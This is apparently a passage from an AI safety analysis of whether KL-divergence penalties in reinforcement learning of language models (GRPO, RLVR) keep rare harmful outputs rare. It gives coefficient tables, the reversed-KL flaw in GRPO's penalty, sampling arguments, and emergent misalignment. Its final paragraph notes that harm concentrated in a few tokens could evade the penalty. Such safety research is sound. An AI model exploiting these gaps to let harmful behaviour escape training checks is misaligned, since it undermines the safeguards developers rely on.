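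In the experiment, training used most of a KL budget on one simple change, much as the worst-case model does. But silence is a mild failure, and nobody measured its original probability. The results come from six agents, because Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward. They also consider both Mixtral and the training too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes.

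Their statement that a KL limit keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely is true when the outcome is impossible under the reference model, or when the budget is far below ln(1/p), which is 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion outcome. A limit of 0.01 nats keeps the probability of such an outcome below 0.08 percent, but at the experiment's 10 and 20 nats the outcome can become more likely than not.

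### Penalties in current practice

Recent papers report the penalty coefficient β more often than the resulting KL divergence. Many concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others.

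In early 2025, Vojnovic and Yun gave 0.04 as the default coefficient for GRPO in TRL, a widely used training library. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in its main GRPO baseline and 0.001 for a language model trained on school mathematics. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests values from 0.001 to 0.3.

The next table shows what such coefficients would guarantee if training reached the exact optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with rewards between 0 and 1. The last column gives the original probability from which a harmful output could rise to 50 percent.

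| Coefficient β | Limit for a one-in-a-billion output | Can rise to 50% from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28 in a billion | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 22 in a million | 45 in a million |
| 0.04 | 98.6% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

At 0.3 and 0.1, the optimum would keep the harmful output rare. At 0.04 and below, its original rarity gives almost no protection if the harmful output earns the full reward and all other outputs earn nothing.

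Strong penalties can hurt performance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a penalty of 0.3 worked well on one planning task, where a small Qwen model solved 83 percent of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematics task, the same penalty gave a solve rate of only 21 percent within eight attempts, compared with 82 percent for a method that rehearses earlier solutions instead.

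Other developers use no penalty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the penalty coefficient β to zero because earlier work had found that a KL penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) notes that setting the coefficient to zero gives methods such as DAPO, which only clip how far each update can move the model. It proves that even without a penalty, training on the model's own samples keeps the KL divergence of each step small. But this limits only the distance from the previous version. The main baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* has the same limitation, because its penalty measures distance from a recent snapshot of the model rather than a trusted original.

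A penalty coefficient β does imply a KL budget. If a model does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, its KL divergence is at most its gain in average reward divided by β. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.3. A β of 0.04 then limits the divergence to 7.5 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of a harmful output from one in a billion to 39 percent. A β of 0.001 limits it to 300 nats, but 20.7 nats is enough to make that output certain.

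The actual divergence may be much lower. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on learning from human feedback, explains that training on a model's own samples favours solutions with a low KL divergence, even without a penalty. The smallest divergence that raises a success rate from 50 to 80 percent on a prompt is 0.19 nats. A developer who measured exactly 0.19 nats could still conclude only that an output with a one-in-a-billion probability before training has a probability below about 1.3 percent afterwards.

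### Penalties on the reversed KL

Some training methods penalise the reversed divergence, KL(Q‖P), deliberately or by accident. Reinforcement learning papers often call this "forward KL" and the ordinary KL(P‖Q) "reverse KL".

Suppose a harmful output earns G more reward than everything else. If its original probability is tiny, the reversed divergence is about −ln(1 − q), so training maximises G · q + β · ln(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives

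q ≈ 1 − β/G

for any G clearly above β. The original probability has dropped out. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version in a study of why models trained with verifiable rewards collapse onto a single way of solving problems. At the optimum, the best-rewarded strategy has a probability of at least 1 − β/G, however rare it was at first, where G is its lead over the second best.

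The following table compares the optimum under the two penalties.

| Extra reward for harm | Ordinary KL, from 10⁻⁹ | Ordinary KL, from 10⁻¹⁸ | Reversed KL, from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2β | 7.4 in a billion | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 50% |
| 5β | 148 in a billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 80% |
| 10β | 22 in a million | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 90% |
| 25β | 98.6% | 72 in a billion | 96% |
| 50β | practically 100% | 99.98% | 98% |

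Under the ordinary penalty, the extra reward needed to make harm common grows with the logarithm of its rarity. Huang, Xu and Li derive a formula showing that it takes 22.9β to bring a one-in-a-billion strategy to 90 percent, and 43.6β for one a billion times rarer. Under the reversed penalty, 10β is enough in both cases. They also show that a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence fails in the same way, since 6.9β is enough however rare the strategy is.

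Vojnovic and Yun found that GRPO's standard penalty acts like the reversed KL. For each sampled response, GRPO computes Schulman's estimator of the ordinary KL divergence, Q/P − ln(Q/P) − 1. However, the training step takes the slope of this expression with the samples held fixed, so it omits the effect of a change in P on which responses the model produces. The remaining slope matches that of the reversed KL, up to a constant that doesn't affect the optimum.

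For a question with two possible answers and groups of two responses, the analysis shows that the better-rewarded answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β, or 96 percent at the default β of 0.04. For very large groups, the minimum is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8 percent. Both minimums hold for any original probability above zero. The analysis leaves out clipping. It also describes only where training can settle, so it doesn't show how long a very rare answer would take to reach these probabilities.

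Developers can easily correct the mistake by multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when sampled, which restores the ordinary KL divergence. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weights that each variant of the penalty needs. A developer who wants the ratio limit of the exact optimum should check this weighting in the training code, because a penalty can give the right KL value and still push the model in a different direction.

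Others choose the reversed KL to keep a model from forgetting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that models trained with an ordinary KL penalty, or with no penalty, still solved only about 85 percent of the problems they could solve before training. Their method applies a reversed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to prompts that the reference model already answers almost perfectly, and no penalty to the others. It improved accuracy on the first attempt and over many attempts.

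A reversed KL penalty can thus preserve good answers, but it remains a poor safeguard against rare harm. The penalty's strength also matters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak, the optimum tends to be concentrated whichever direction of KL is used.

### Can training find a one-in-a-billion output?

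An optimum describes where training would end if it could try every response, but real training rewards only the responses the model produces. The training runs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* use 1,024 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 140 steps, or about 1.15 million responses per run. If each response had a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, a run would have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing any harmful responses. A reward for harm, however high, would therefore usually have no direct effect.

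This is probably the best practical reason to expect ordinary training to stay far from the worst case, but it is incomplete because a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Rewarding one response therefore also changes the probability of others. In Huang, Xu and Li's simple approximation, an update that reinforces one response raises the log probability of another in proportion to how well their gradients align. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code also makes harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

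A KL penalty does little to prevent the early part of such a rise. Increasing the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in a million adds at least 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats of KL divergence, so with β = 0.04 the penalty can be as low as 0.00000024 reward points. At one in a million, a run of 1.15 million responses has a 68 percent chance of including a harmful one. Once one appears, the reward can directly affect its probability.

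If the reward depends on only a few tokens, training can increase it while adding little to the KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models that earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own samples. It argues that a penalty summed over tokens favours changing only the final answer, because every change to the reasoning before it would add to the penalty. A model that turns harmful at one or two decisive tokens could gain reward in the same way, while the rest of its text stayed close to the reference model's.
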